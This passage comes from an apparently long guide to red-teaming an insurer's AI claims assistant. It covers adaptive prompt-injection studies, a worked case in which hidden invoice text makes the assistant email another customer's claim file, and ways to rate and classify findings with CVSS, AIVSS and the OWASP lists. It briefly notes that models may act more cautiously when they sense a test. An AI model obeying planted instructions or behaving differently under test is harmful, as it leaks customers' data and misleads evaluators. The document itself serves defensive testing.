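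More recent models are also vulnerable. *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven web-browsing agents on 1,024 tasks, using malicious instructions mostly from real websites. The original instructions succeeded on 0.49% to 4.00% of tasks, depending on the agent. AI models then rewrote each failed instruction in response to the agent's behaviour, with up to 64 attempts in total. Success rates rose to between 31% and 95%. Part of that increase comes from the extra attempts, since each original instruction was tried only once. Sending the unchanged instructions 64 times would have shown how much.

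An average can hide the result that matters most to the insurer. With adaptive attacks, Claude Sonnet 5 gave the answer the attacker wanted in 41% of the tasks that required only an answer. The attacks succeeded in 8% of the tasks that required it to change something in the application. The 8% figure is more relevant here because the invoice attack needs the assistant to send an email, although the insurer's system is different.

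CAISI's experiment separates adaptation from repetition more clearly. Red teamers developed new attacks on some of the tasks and tested them on others. The new attacks succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 11% for the strongest existing attack. The model is now old, so these figures are weak evidence about current systems, but the claims team could use the same design.

Other comparisons are harder to interpret because the test cases differ. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), the highest success rate against each defence averaged 21.7% with fixed attacks and 41.8% with adaptive ones. But the first figure comes from 420 cases and the second from 40 chosen because they were vulnerable, so the choice of cases may explain some of the gap.

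Adaptive attacks do not always succeed more often than standard ones. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) tested a defence that works outside the model and reports a 2.6% success rate for an adaptive attack, compared with 4.2% for a standard one. The paper acknowledges that its adaptive attack may have been weak. *RAISED* (2026) reports a similar problem in testing another defence. Its automated attacker learned from its successes, but in most set-ups it had none. The paper concludes that "a failed optimization run is not evidence of adaptive robustness". The claims team can check for this problem by first running its adaptive attacker with the filter off. If the attacker can't get a file out of the unprotected assistant, its failure with the filter on is almost no evidence that the filter works.

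Recent models also often classify a conversation as a likely test, and may behave more cautiously when they do. A low success rate on a test copy with fictitious customers is therefore weaker evidence about the live assistant than its confidence interval suggests.

### When one success is enough

An insurer might object that these calculations are irrelevant, because one leaked claim file is a data breach whether the attack works 6% of the time or 0.6%.

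The objection is right about the decision to fix the weakness. *Comparison requires valid measurement* accepts that much red teaming serves as an "existence proof", which shows that a failure is possible without measuring how often it happens. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents and found at least one successful attack against each of the 13 models. A company that uses one of those models can't dismiss the threat just because most attempts failed. CAISI makes the same point about the contest's five tasks, noting that stealing a user's files had a low success rate but would do far more harm than sending an innocuous email to a stranger.

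The insurer still needs the rate to check whether its repair worked. Suppose an engineer changes the filter, sends the invoice 20 more times and sees no leak. If the true leak rate were still 6%, the chance of that result would be 0.94^20, or 29%. The engineer needs about 50 attempts to bring that chance below 5%, and needs the original measurement to calculate that number.

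## How should a finding be written up and rated?

To get the leak repaired, the claims team has to write up its 12 successes in 200 emails as a finding. The finding should give an engineer enough detail to reproduce the leak and a manager enough to judge how urgent the repair is.

| Field | Why the record needs it |
|---|---|
| Identifier | Lets repair tickets and later reports refer to the same finding |
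| Title | Tells a busy reader who can do what; "Prompt injection" alone does not |
| Affected component and version | Shows which engineers must act, and on which version |
| Attacker and preconditions | Shows who could carry out the attack and what they would need |
| Steps | Let an engineer reproduce the failure |
| Evidence | Lets a sceptical reader check that it happened |
| Success rate | Tells engineers how many attempts they may need before they see the failure |
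| Consequence | Separates the harm that testers observed from the harm they infer |
| Underlying weakness | Directs the repair at the cause |
| Severity | Helps the insurer decide what to fix first |
| Proposed remedy | Gives the system's owners a starting point |
| Status | Shows whether the finding is open, fixed or accepted, and who is responsible |

Each weakness that someone could fix independently needs its own finding. The team's direct tests showed that the lookup tool returns any customer's record to any request. That flaw would remain even if the insurer stopped the invoice attack, so it is a second finding.

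### Attack, weakness and harm

*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* sets out the terms Microsoft's AI red team uses to describe every vulnerability. The system is what the team tests, and the actor is the person the team imitates. Tactics, techniques and procedures describe the attack, from its broad stages to the exact steps. The weakness is the flaw that makes the attack possible, the impact is the resulting harm, and a mitigation is a measure against the weakness. One attack can exploit several weaknesses and cause several kinds of harm, and one weakness may need several mitigations.

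A test of an AI service that processes videos shows why the attack and the weakness it exploits belong in separate fields. Microsoft's testers sent the service a malicious playlist file. The weakness was an outdated version of FFmpeg, a video-processing program, which let the file make the server contact internal systems. An attacker could have used this to gain extra privileges. The service's engineers updated FFmpeg and isolated it from the network. If the testers had recorded only the malicious file, the engineers might have blocked similar files and kept the outdated program.

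The insurer could make the same mistake if the claims report named "white text in PDFs" as the problem. Engineers might then make the mail reader discard white text, but a criminal could put the instruction in small black type instead. The underlying weaknesses are that the model sometimes obeys text in attachments and that the email tool sends messages to any address.

The harm needs a separate field because the same weaknesses can cause other kinds of harm. For example, a hidden instruction might make the assistant promise payment to a garage, even after the insurer has restricted access to claim records.

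At Microsoft, the red team identifies risks and the product teams develop the mitigations. The claims testers should likewise label their remedy as a proposal. They may not know that the assistant sends thousands of emails a day when they suggest that staff approve each one.

### Rating the finding with CVSS

Security teams commonly rate software flaws with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which scores them from 0 to 10. Scores up to 3.9 are low, 4.0 to 6.9 medium, 7.0 to 8.9 high, and 9.0 or above critical. FIRST, an international association of security teams, maintains the system.

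In the current version, 4.0, the rater first chooses a value for each of 11 base metrics, which Sophos' *Prioritizing patching* lists. Five describe how difficult the attack is. The other six describe the loss of confidentiality, integrity (whether data remains correct) and availability, both in the vulnerable system and in other systems the attack affects. The claims team might choose these values.

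| Base metric | Value | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Attack vector | Network | The attacker can send the email from anywhere |
| Attack complexity | Low | The attack needs no inside knowledge |
| Attack requirements | None | The mailbox accepts email from anyone |
| Privileges required | None | The attacker needs no account with the insurer |
| User interaction | None | No employee has to open the invoice |
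| Confidentiality, vulnerable system | High | An outsider can obtain another customer's claim details |
| Integrity and availability, vulnerable system | None | The attack does not alter or block any records |
| All three impacts, other systems | None | The team counts the claim records as part of the assistant |

An online calculator converts these values into a base score of 8.7, which is high. It also produces a vector string, a short code that records every choice in the table. In this code, "AV:N" means the attack vector is the network, and "VC:H" means the loss of confidentiality in the vulnerable system is high.

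FIRST's *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023) requires anyone who publishes a score to publish the vector too, so that readers can see how the rater reached it. A reader who disagrees with the team's score can then point to the specific rating choice they dispute.

The CVSS score measures severity. *Vulnerability Metrics*, from the US government's National Vulnerability Database, states that CVSS "is not a measure of risk". The base score stays at 8.7 whether criminals send the insurer doctored invoices every day or have never tried. Raters can adjust the score for known attacks and for their own organisation's circumstances. If they don't, the calculation assumes the worst case for both.

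CVSS has no metric for how often an attack succeeds, so two raters could score an attack that works 6% of the time differently. One could set "attack requirements" to "present" because success depends partly on chance and the attacker may need several tries. The other could choose "none" because sending more emails takes almost no effort. All ten worked examples in OWASP's scoring system for AI agents use "none", including one that involves incremental prompt injection.

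The impact metrics also miss many harms that an AI system can cause. For example, a reply that wrongly denies flood cover reveals no secrets and leaves the service running. Version 4.0 has a supplemental metric for danger to people, but FIRST specifies that supplemental metrics do not change the final score. Organisations can account for this danger when they adjust a score to their own circumstances, but financial losses and abusive replies still have no obvious place in the score.

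### How AIVSS builds its score

The OWASP AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) starts from the CVSS score and adds to it according to what the agent can do, on the premise that a flaw does more damage in software that can act on its own, use tools and remember past sessions. The current version, 0.8, came out on 19 March 2026 (Huang, 2026, *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*).

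The rater scores the agent on each of ten factors as 0 (absent), 0.5 (limited) or 1 (full). These are the claims team's invented ratings.

| Factor | Rating | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 1 | Sends emails without approval |
| Tools | 1 | Reads any claim record and writes to any address |
| Natural-language control | 1 | Text in an email can trigger both tools |
| Use of context | 0.5 | Relies on the email thread and a few documents |
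| Varying behaviour | 1 | Gives different answers, with only a weak filter as a guard |
| Opacity | 0.5 | The insurer has the tool logs but not the supplier's |
| Memory | 0.5 | Uses the current thread but remembers nothing across cases |
| Changing identity | 0 | Always uses the same service account |
| Work with other agents | 0 | Exchanges no messages with them |
| Self-modification | 0 | Cannot change its own instructions or tools |
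| **Sum** | **5.5** | |

Two formulas then give the score:

> uplift = ( 10 − CVSS base score ) × ( factor sum ÷ 10 ) × threat multiplier
>
> AIVSS score = ( CVSS base score + uplift ) × mitigation factor

The threat multiplier is 1 if criminals already exploit the flaw, 0.97 if a working attack exists and 0.5 if the flaw is only theoretical. The mitigation factor is 1 if defences are absent or ineffective, 0.83 if they are partial and 0.67 if they are strong and the organisation has validated them.

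The team has a working attack, so the threat multiplier is 0.97. The team keeps the mitigation factor at its default of 1 because the attack succeeded with the filter on. The uplift is 1.3 × 0.55 × 0.97, or 0.69, and the final score is 9.4, which is critical.

Another rater might call the filter a partial defence, since OWASP's description of that level includes incomplete measures. The score would then be 9.39 × 0.83, or 7.8, which is still rated high but is lower than the original CVSS score. Under this formula, no flaw can score above 8.3 with partial defences or above 6.7 with strong ones. The choice of mitigation factor can matter more than all ten agent factors together, so the report should print it beside the score. OWASP describes the 0.67 factor for strong defences as provisional, pending data from real deployments.

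The uplift is most informative when the CVSS score is low. In one of OWASP's examples, an attacker gradually shifts the goal of a long-running assistant until the assistant gives inaccurate answers. The flaw scores 2.1 in CVSS and 7.1 in AIVSS. In such cases, OWASP advises restricting the agent's autonomy, tools or memory, because repairing the technical flaw alone would barely reduce the risk. A flaw that already scores 9.4 in CVSS can gain at most 0.6, however powerful the agent is.

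AIVSS may not help much with deciding what to fix first. Seven of OWASP's ten worked examples are rated critical and the other three high. OWASP also warns against averaging scores or ranking findings within a band by their decimals. An insurer with five critical findings would need another way to order them.

### A simple matrix

With a risk matrix, the team rates impact and likelihood separately and looks up the combination in a table. The levels need definitions that suit the organisation. The insurer could define high impact as confidential data reaching an outsider, or serious physical or financial harm to a customer. Medium impact would be harm that staff can reverse, and low impact would be inconvenience. For attacks, it could define likelihood as the chance that at least one of 20 emails succeeds, because a criminal sends 20 in the insurer's threat model.

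| Impact | Likelihood below 10% | Likelihood 10% to 50% | Likelihood above 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Medium | High | Critical |
| Medium | Low | Medium | High |
| Low | Low | Low | Medium |

At a 6% success rate, an attacker who sends 20 independent emails has a 71% chance of at least one leak, which makes the finding critical. That chance is 51% at the lower end of the success rate's confidence interval and 88% at the upper end, so the finding is still critical at both ends, though only just at the lower one.

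This matrix uses the measured success rate, which neither scoring system does, and it works for any kind of harm. But its cut-offs are arbitrary, and the insurer's ratings can't be compared with those of a company that uses other definitions. It also doesn't account for how many criminals are likely to try the attack. For the claims assistant, the matrix is the best choice for the main rating, with the CVSS vector listed alongside for security staff who use CVSS to track all flaws.

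### Whether raters agree

Evidence on CVSS suggests that raters often disagree about the severity of traditional security flaws, although *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* describes it as usually straightforward to assess, unlike the severity of harmful content. In *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023) asked 196 CVSS 3.1 users to rate common types of flaw.

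One of these flaws resembles the invoice attack. A malformed PDF could exploit Adobe Acrobat, and about 60% of raters chose "local" as the attack vector because the flaw was in a program on the victim's computer. The other 40% chose "network" because the PDF could arrive by email. The official answer was "local". Raters could disagree in the same way about the invoice if some of them treat the model rather than the whole assistant as the vulnerable system.

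Nine months later, 59 of the participants rated some of the flaws again, and 68% gave a different severity. Years of experience with CVSS made no measurable difference to accuracy, but people who consulted the documentation while rating were more accurate. About 30% had never read it.

The study probably overstates how much raters disagree about a typical flaw, because Wunder and colleagues chose metrics that they knew experts found difficult. One of the worst was "scope", which recorded whether the damage spread beyond the vulnerable component. CVSS 4.0 removed it, but raters still have to decide where one system ends and another begins.

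Two raters can score the same AI flaw differently. In June 2025, Microsoft disclosed that an outsider could inject commands into Microsoft 365 Copilot, its AI office assistant, and obtain information. GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), an entry in a public vulnerability database, lists two CVSS 3.1 ratings for the flaw, 9.3 (critical) from Microsoft and 7.5 (high) from NVD. Both judged the attack easy and the loss of confidentiality high. The scores differ because only Microsoft judged that the damage extended beyond Copilot and that an attacker could alter some data.

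The two also disagree outside AI. NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for Microsoft Corporation* (2025) gave Microsoft 82.2 out of 100 for how closely its ratings matched NVD's own.

Two members of the claims team should therefore rate each finding separately, with the definitions open, and then discuss any differences. CVSS ratings in the study took a median of five minutes, so a second rating adds little time. If the two still disagree, the report should give both ratings and the choice on which the raters differ. A second rating is even more important for harmful content, because raters may disagree about whether any harm occurred.

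### The complete record

The finished record for the claims assistant's main finding might look like this. All entries are invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Identifier | CA-01 |
| Title | An outsider can obtain another customer's claim details by emailing a doctored invoice |
| Affected component and version | Mail reader, language model and email tool; Model M of 17 August 2026, system prompt 14, filter 3; tested on the test copy |
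| Attacker and preconditions | Anyone with an email account who can identify another customer's claim; no inside knowledge of the assistant |
| Steps | 1. Email the restricted file INV-3 to the test mailbox from a permitted outside address. 2. Wait two minutes. 3. Search outgoing mail for another customer's invented name. 4. Restore the mailbox before trying again |
| Evidence | Numbered logs of all 200 attempts; screenshots of the 12 outgoing emails; digital fingerprint of INV-3 |
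| Success rate | 12 of 200 emails on 19 October 2026, filter on: 6%, with a 95% confidence interval of 3.5% to 10.2%. The model looked up the other record in 60 attempts. None of 150 PDFs without hidden text caused a leak |
| Consequence | Observed: a fictitious claim file reached the testers' address. Inferred: an outsider could obtain any customer's file, because the lookup tool does not check who is asking (see CA-02) |
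| Underlying weakness | The model sometimes obeys text in attachments, and the email tool writes to any address without approval |
| Severity | Critical: high impact, and a 71% chance of a leak in 20 emails. CVSS 4.0: 8.7, vector attached. AIVSS 0.8: 9.4, with factor sum 5.5, threat multiplier 0.97 and mitigation factor 1 |
| Proposed remedy | Require staff approval for emails to addresses missing from the customer's record; do not rely on the filter alone |
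| Status | Open. Testers phoned the duty security manager on 7 October, when the attack first worked. Owner: head of claims systems. No retest yet |

The success rate entry gives engineers a second clue. The model looked up the wrong record five times as often as a file leaked, so something stopped the other 48 attempts before any email reached the testers. If engineers can find out what it was, they may be able to make it work every time. The team can add the framework identifiers in an extra row once it has mapped the finding.

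### Findings without an attacker

Some failures happen to people who are using the system normally. Microsoft's red team imitates these users as well as attackers, and has tested how chatbots respond to someone who has lost a relative or talks about self-harm. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* says the same harmful content is probably worse when an ordinary user receives it than when an attacker does, because the attacker had to work for it and the ordinary user never asked for it.

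Suppose that a later test sends the claims assistant 300 ordinary questions about flood damage from customers whose policies cover it, and in 6 replies the assistant says that they are not covered. The record needs a few changes:

- The attacker field becomes a description of the user and the situation, such as a policyholder asking about a flooded kitchen.
- The steps give the exact questions and confirm that the tester did not push the assistant towards a wrong answer.
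- The evidence includes the correct answer and the name of the policy specialist who confirmed it.
- The success rate becomes a failure rate, here 2%.
- The weakness field states whether the search function fetched the wrong policy wording or the model misread the right one, because these need different repairs.

Likelihood also needs a different definition, since nobody is repeatedly trying to cause the failure. If customers ask 500 such questions a month, a 2% failure rate would mislead about ten of them. Some might give up a valid claim worth thousands of pounds. If the insurer's matrix defined high likelihood for ordinary use as at least one affected customer a month, this finding would be critical.

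The same finding would score 0 under CVSS if the rater saw no loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability. With a base score of 0 and the factors above, its AIVSS score would be 10 × 0.55 × 0.97, or 5.3. Any other finding on this assistant with no CVSS impact would also score 5.3, however much the customer lost by following the bad advice. OWASP designed AIVSS for security flaws, so the team should not use it for this kind of finding.

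A single output is often not enough to show a problem. To look for gender bias in an image generator, Microsoft's testers wrote prompts that did not specify anyone's gender, such as one about a secretary talking to a boss. They ran each prompt 50 times and labelled the people in the pictures by hand. One picture of a female secretary would not have shown bias, so the evidence in such a finding is the whole set of labels.

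### Showing evidence safely

Anyone who can read a prompt injection can copy it, so OWASP treats a working demonstration as almost equivalent to an active attack and gives it a multiplier of 0.97. Removing the exact wording helps, but a detailed enough description can still be dangerous because attackers can use an AI system to turn it into a working attack.

The doctored invoice should be a separate encrypted file in the restricted appendix. The finding can include the file's digital fingerprint, a code computed from its contents. An engineer who receives the file can recompute the code to confirm that the file is the one the testers used. A criminal who doesn't have the file can't use the fingerprint.

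Testers should delete sensitive text from a PDF instead of covering it with a black box. Software can often still extract the text underneath, just as the mail reader extracted white text from the invoice. Testers should redact screenshots just as carefully, because even those with fictitious customers can reveal staff names or internal addresses.

A reader may also give the report to an AI assistant, for example to summarise it, and the assistant might follow a working injection in the main text. This is another reason to keep attack texts in separate files, with a warning not to open them with AI tools.

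For dangerous content, the report can give the topic of the request, the sentence in which the model agreed to help and an expert's judgement of whether the rest of the response would have worked. Microsoft's red team uses specialists for medicine, cybersecurity and weapons because AI judges are less reliable in those fields. For abusive content, a description of the category and the number of cases are often enough, with one partly obscured example if readers need to see how severe the content was.

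### Forms for reporting flaws

Public vulnerability records show that outsiders need little detail about a flaw. The GCVE entry for the Copilot flaw includes no prompt and says in one sentence that an unauthorised attacker could use injected commands to disclose information.

The same form leaves out much that an engineer would need, including a success rate and the model's settings. Its version field contains only a dash; Copilot is a hosted service, so customers have no version number to compare. The form's weakness code covers injection flaws in general, including those in software without any AI. A team that adapts this form for AI findings should add the test date, the model version if known, the number of attempts and the success criterion.

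The insurer also needs a shorter form for people outside the test. A customer who receives a stranger's claim details cannot be expected to know the model version or calculate a severity score. The form can ask when the failure happened, what the customer sent, what came back and how to contact them. It should tell them not to try to reproduce the failure or forward the stranger's details. The insurer's staff can find the matching logs and complete the technical fields.

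## How is the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications used to classify findings?

The record of the invoice attack still lacks its framework identifiers. Many red teams take the first from the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications, a list of security risk categories. When reports share these codes, the insurer's security staff can find every prompt injection issue across them, even if each testing firm titles its findings differently.

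OWASP (2026) describes the current Top 10, released in August 2026, as a community-driven guide to the most critical security risks in applications built on large language models. Hundreds of specialists contributed to it, and it gives attack scenarios and mitigations for each risk. OWASP earlier described the list as an "awareness document" and a starting point for people new to the field.

The list is not a test procedure or a certificate. It doesn't specify how many attacks to run or what counts as a pass, so a supplier who says its product "passed the OWASP Top 10" has told the insurer very little. OWASP publishes its testing methods separately, in the guides the claims team used to plan its work. The list has no legal force, but Respan's *OWASP LLM Top 10* (2026) notes that auditors and corporate buyers treat it as a baseline.

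### The ten entries

The examples in the right-hand column are invented, and most of them describe failures that the claims team did not find.

| 2026 code and name | Meaning | Example at the insurer |
|---|---|---|
| LLM01 Prompt Injection | Input changes the model's behaviour in ways the developer did not intend | Hidden text in an invoice triggers the email tool |
| LLM02 Sensitive Information Disclosure | Confidential data gets out through an unauthorised channel | A stranger receives a claim file |
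| LLM03 Excessive Agency | The system has more functions, permissions or autonomy than its task needs | The email tool writes to any address without approval |
| LLM04 Supply Chain | A model, dataset or software component from outside is compromised or is not what it appears to be | The supplier unknowingly hosts a tampered model |
| LLM05 Data and Model Poisoning | Someone corrupts the data that trains, tunes or feeds the model | A planted document in the policy library misleads every customer |
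| LLM06 Unbounded Consumption | Weak limits on use lead to outages, huge bills or copying of the model | Two automatic mail programs answer each other all night |
| LLM07 Misinformation | Wrong but believable output influences a person or another program | The assistant wrongly denies flood cover |
| LLM08 Hidden Context Exposure | Someone extracts instructions or operating details that users should not see | A reply reveals which claims staff never check |
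| LLM09 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses | Flaws in the numerical index behind a search let someone manipulate results or reach restricted text | A search gives an outsider internal handling notes |
| LLM10 Improper Output Handling | Another program uses the model's output without checking it | Code in a reply runs in a claims handler's browser |

OWASP added newer kinds of attack to existing entries instead of creating separate entries for them. Prompt injection (LLM01) now includes instructions hidden in images and audio, so if the claims team later succeeds with an attack hidden in a scanned invoice, that finding will also be classified as LLM01.

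### How OWASP ranked the risks

Practitioners' votes alone decided the order of the list in earlier editions. For 2026, OWASP also collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of harm caused by AI. Steve Wilson, who founded the list, told the software security company ReversingLabs that the project built classifiers to sort the incidents, and that 6,639 contained enough detail. The vote counted for 75% of the final ranking and the incident data for 25%. The project leaders gave the vote more weight so that one unusual year of data could not overturn the judgement of hundreds of practitioners.

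Sensitive Information Disclosure, which stayed second, and Excessive Agency, which rose from sixth to third, ranked similarly in the vote and the incident data. The two rankings differed sharply for prompt injection and misinformation. Prompt injection would have dropped out of the top ten on incident counts alone, but the vote kept it first. Misinformation was near the bottom in the vote and near the top in the incident data, and it ended up seventh, two places higher than in 2025.

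*OWASP LLM Top 10 2026*, an article from the software company Mend.io, attributes the gap over misinformation to practitioners' focus on attackers, although many damaging failures involve no attacker. The choice of databases may also have contributed, because a database of AI harm is likely to contain many cases of people acting on a wrong answer, whatever security specialists think of the risk.

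Ranks reflect industry-wide priorities, so they should not affect the severity of a single finding. Improper Output Handling fell from fifth to tenth even though OWASP widened its scope. Advait Patel, who created the OWASP tool DockSec, told ReversingLabs that the entry fell because the risks above it had become more urgent. A finding in this tenth-ranked category could still be critical, for example if a reply from the claims assistant ran code in a handler's browser and exposed every open case.

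### Testing the "defense effect"

OWASP attributes the low count for prompt injection to a "defense effect". Companies work hard to stop these attacks, so "fewer clean exploits reach a public database", as quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. If OWASP is right, the count understates the danger.

The explanation is plausible but hard to confirm from a count of incidents. Better defences lower the count by making attacks succeed less often, but a low count could equally mean that few criminals have tried, or that victims have not noticed or reported the attacks.

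Some evidence suggests that defences are too weak to be the whole explanation. Wilson himself told ReversingLabs that attackers' techniques are improving faster than models' ability to detect them. Nasr and colleagues' adaptive attacks beat most of the defences they were tested against, and participants in CAISI's contest hijacked every model. If many skilled criminals were making the same effort, the public record would probably contain more successes. However, these tests are weaker evidence about companies that restrict what a hijacked model can do, because those restrictions could prevent an incident even when the injection works.

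OWASP's explanation also has trouble with Sensitive Information Disclosure. Companies spend heavily on preventing leaks too, yet the vote and the incident data agree for that category. The difference may lie in how the classifiers sorted the incidents. A customer of the insurer might discover that a stranger has her claim file without learning about the white text in the invoice. A public record of that incident would describe a leak, and a classifier would probably file it under disclosure. Prompt injection would then be undercounted even if nobody had any defences.

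OWASP could check this by sampling the disclosure incidents and investigating how many began with an injection. It could also examine the 1,075 incidents that lacked enough detail to classify, about 14% of the total, in case injections are over-represented among them.

Until someone does this work, the low count is poor evidence that prompt injection is rare or that defences are succeeding, though Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) concludes the latter. The insurer has better evidence about its own system, because its testers measured how often the invoice attack works.

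### Why every code needs its edition

OWASP numbers the entries by rank, so the codes change meaning when the ranking changes. Respan's comparison of the editions shows what each code meant in a given year.

| Code | 2023 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM01 | Prompt Injection | Prompt Injection | Prompt Injection |
| LLM02 | Insecure Output Handling | Sensitive Information Disclosure | Sensitive Information Disclosure |
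| LLM03 | Training Data Poisoning | Supply Chain | Excessive Agency |
| LLM04 | Model Denial of Service | Data and Model Poisoning | Supply Chain |
| LLM05 | Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | Improper Output Handling | Data and Model Poisoning |
| LLM06 | Sensitive Information Disclosure | Excessive Agency | Unbounded Consumption |
| LLM07 | Insecure Plugin Design | System Prompt Leakage | Misinformation |
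| LLM08 | Excessive Agency | Vector and Embedding Weaknesses | Hidden Context Exposure |
| LLM09 | Overreliance | Misinformation | Vector and Embedding Weaknesses |
| LLM10 | Model Theft | Unbounded Consumption | Improper Output Handling |

LLM06 has had three meanings in three editions. Suppose the insurer's 2025 report listed three findings under LLM06 because the assistant had too many permissions, and the 2026 report lists none under that code. A manager comparing the two could conclude that engineers had fixed the permissions, when the testers had recorded the same problems under LLM03.

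Websites add to the confusion. A table in Cyber Security News' *OWASP Releases GenAI LLM Top 10 2026* lists LLM06 as "Insecure Output Handling", which is wrong for every edition. Agentic AI Secured's *OWASP LLM Top 10 (2026) mapped to tools* still uses LLM06 for Excessive Agency, despite its title. OWASP's own site was briefly misleading as well. Eric (2026), in *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 全覽*, found that its main page for the list still presented the 2025 edition as the latest more than a week after the new one had appeared elsewhere on the site.

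The claims team should therefore copy its codes from the OWASP document and write the code, year and name together, as in "LLM01:2026 Prompt Injection", so that readers can use the name to catch a mistyped number. The team should also keep a copy of the document it used. When Eric first checked, the cover was dated 4 August, but a week later the document gave its publication date as still to be decided.

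When the insurer updates old reports, it can't always replace one code with another. The 2025 entry for system prompt leakage became Hidden Context Exposure, which also covers tool descriptions and policy text that the software fetches for the model. OWASP split the 2023 entry on insecure plugins between Excessive Agency and Supply Chain. Someone has to reread such findings to choose the new code, and should keep the original code beside it so that readers can trace the old report.

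### Classifying the invoice attack

Several entries fit the invoice attack, and a report that lists them all without explanation gives engineers little guidance. The claims team gives each finding up to three categories, under a rule that it prints in the report:

- The primary category describes the first failure in the chain of events that the evidence supports.
- A contributing category describes another weakness that allowed this failure to cause harm.
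- The consequence describes the harm that the testers observed.

The primary category is LLM01:2026 Prompt Injection, because the attack began when the model acted on hidden text. *なぜ今、OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026を読むべきか 第2回* (2026), a column by the Japanese IT company NTTデータ先端技術, quotes a very similar case from OWASP's entry, in which text planted in a trusted channel, such as a support ticket, makes a model use its own higher privileges for the attacker. Here, the assistant can open the insurer's claim records, which a stranger cannot.

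The contributing category is LLM03:2026 Excessive Agency, which OWASP divides into excessive functionality, permissions and autonomy. Citadelo's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) gives an example of excessive functionality: a tool that only needs to summarise emails but can also send them. The claims assistant does need to send emails, because answering customers is part of its job. However, its permissions are excessive because it can write to any address, and its autonomy is excessive because nobody approves the message. If the tool could write only to addresses in the customer's record, the model might still follow the instructions in the invoice, but the file would not reach the stranger.

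LLM02:2026 Sensitive Information Disclosure describes the consequence of the 12 attempts in which a claim file arrived. The 48 attempts that stopped at the record lookup are evidence of prompt injection but not of disclosure.

A diagram in the 2026 edition supports this division. According to Eric, OWASP arranged the entries in rings, with ways into a system on the outside, weaknesses that amplify an attack in the middle, and final impacts at the centre. Excessive Agency is in the middle ring with Hidden Context Exposure, Vector and Embedding Weaknesses, and Improper Output Handling. But the rings overlap. If a criminal had taken over one of the assistant's tools, Excessive Agency could be the way in, so the team has to classify each attack from its evidence rather than from the diagram.

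The team rejected Improper Output Handling for the invoice finding because the email tool handled the message exactly as its designers intended. That category is the easiest to choose by mistake here, since the model's output went straight to the tool. It would fit if the tool had mistaken the model's text for code or a command. Recording the rejected category and the reason takes one sentence and saves the next team from repeating the argument.

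The claims team keeps prompt injection as the primary category because two teams with the same logs are more likely to agree on what happened first than on the best repair. Engineers might prefer to choose the primary category by the best place for a repair. That would put Excessive Agency first, in keeping with OWASP's advice, quoted by Invicti, to "stop trying to build a model that cannot be fooled" and to limit the damage instead. The team's proposed remedy still targets the email tool. When the insurer counts findings by category, it should include the contributing categories, or the permission problem will not show up in its statistics.

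A finding under LLM03 should state the system's task, because readers can't judge which permissions are excessive without knowing it. Not everyone accepts that less agency makes a system safer. Larry Maccherone, founder of the software company Lumenize, told ReversingLabs that an AI system needs enough freedom to find and repair its own security gaps. That may matter for software designed to repair itself, but the claims assistant doesn't do that, and being able to email strangers doesn't help it do its job.

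### Findings that fit less neatly

The same rule gives the following results for the team's other invented findings.

| Finding | Primary | Contributing | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| CA-01: doctored invoice leaks a claim file | LLM01:2026 Prompt Injection | LLM03:2026 Excessive Agency | LLM02:2026 Sensitive Information Disclosure |
| CA-02: lookup tool returns any record to any request | LLM03:2026 Excessive Agency | None | LLM02:2026 Sensitive Information Disclosure (inferred) |
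| Wrong answers about flood cover | LLM07:2026 Misinformation | None shown | No entry for a customer's financial loss |

The testers found the lookup flaw by calling the tool directly, without prompt injection. It is also an ordinary access control failure, which the team could label A01:2025 Broken Access Control from OWASP's older Top 10 for web applications. That second label may get the finding to the right engineers faster, because they can fix the tool without knowing anything about language models. Dave Hayes of the identity software company FusionAuth told ReversingLabs that if a fooled agent can reach only one record instead of a whole database, a breach becomes "a log entry". For the insurer's customer, one leaked file would still be a breach, though a much smaller one.

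The flood finding belongs under Misinformation, whichever component caused the wrong answers. A wrong search result alone does not qualify as LLM09, which covers weaknesses that let someone manipulate the search or access text they should not see.

Some failures don't fit any entry in the list well. An assistant that gives rude answers to customers with foreign names could do serious harm without leaking data, exceeding its permissions or stating anything false. The team should write "no matching entry" in such cases. If it forces the finding into the nearest category, the insurer's statistics will be wrong and the finding may go to people who can't fix it.

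### When to add the Top 10 for Agentic Applications

In December 2025, OWASP published a separate Top 10 for Agentic Applications, coded ASI01 to ASI10. The LLM list treats the model as a component of an application, while the agentic list covers models that use tools, keep memories between sessions or trigger events in other systems. OWASP advises teams to read both, since many real incidents involve both kinds of risk.

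Mend.io's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* suggests three questions for deciding which list applies: whether the system can call tools, whether it keeps information between sessions, and what it can write to. The claims assistant keeps no information between cases, but it calls two tools and sends emails that can't be recalled, so the insurer needs both lists. A report on a chatbot that only answers questions about policy wordings could omit the agentic list.

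The invoice attack most closely matches two agentic entries. ASI01 Agent Goal Hijack applies because the hidden text replaces the assistant's task with the attacker's, and ASI02 Tool Misuse and Exploitation applies because the assistant then uses legitimate tools to cause harm. These codes add little to LLM01 and LLM03 in this case. The agentic list would be more useful if the insurer gave the assistant a lasting memory or connected it to a garage's booking agent, because the list has separate entries for poisoned memory and insecure messages between agents.

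Each list has its own editions, and the agentic list has 2026 in its title despite its publication date. The invented record therefore names both documents in full:

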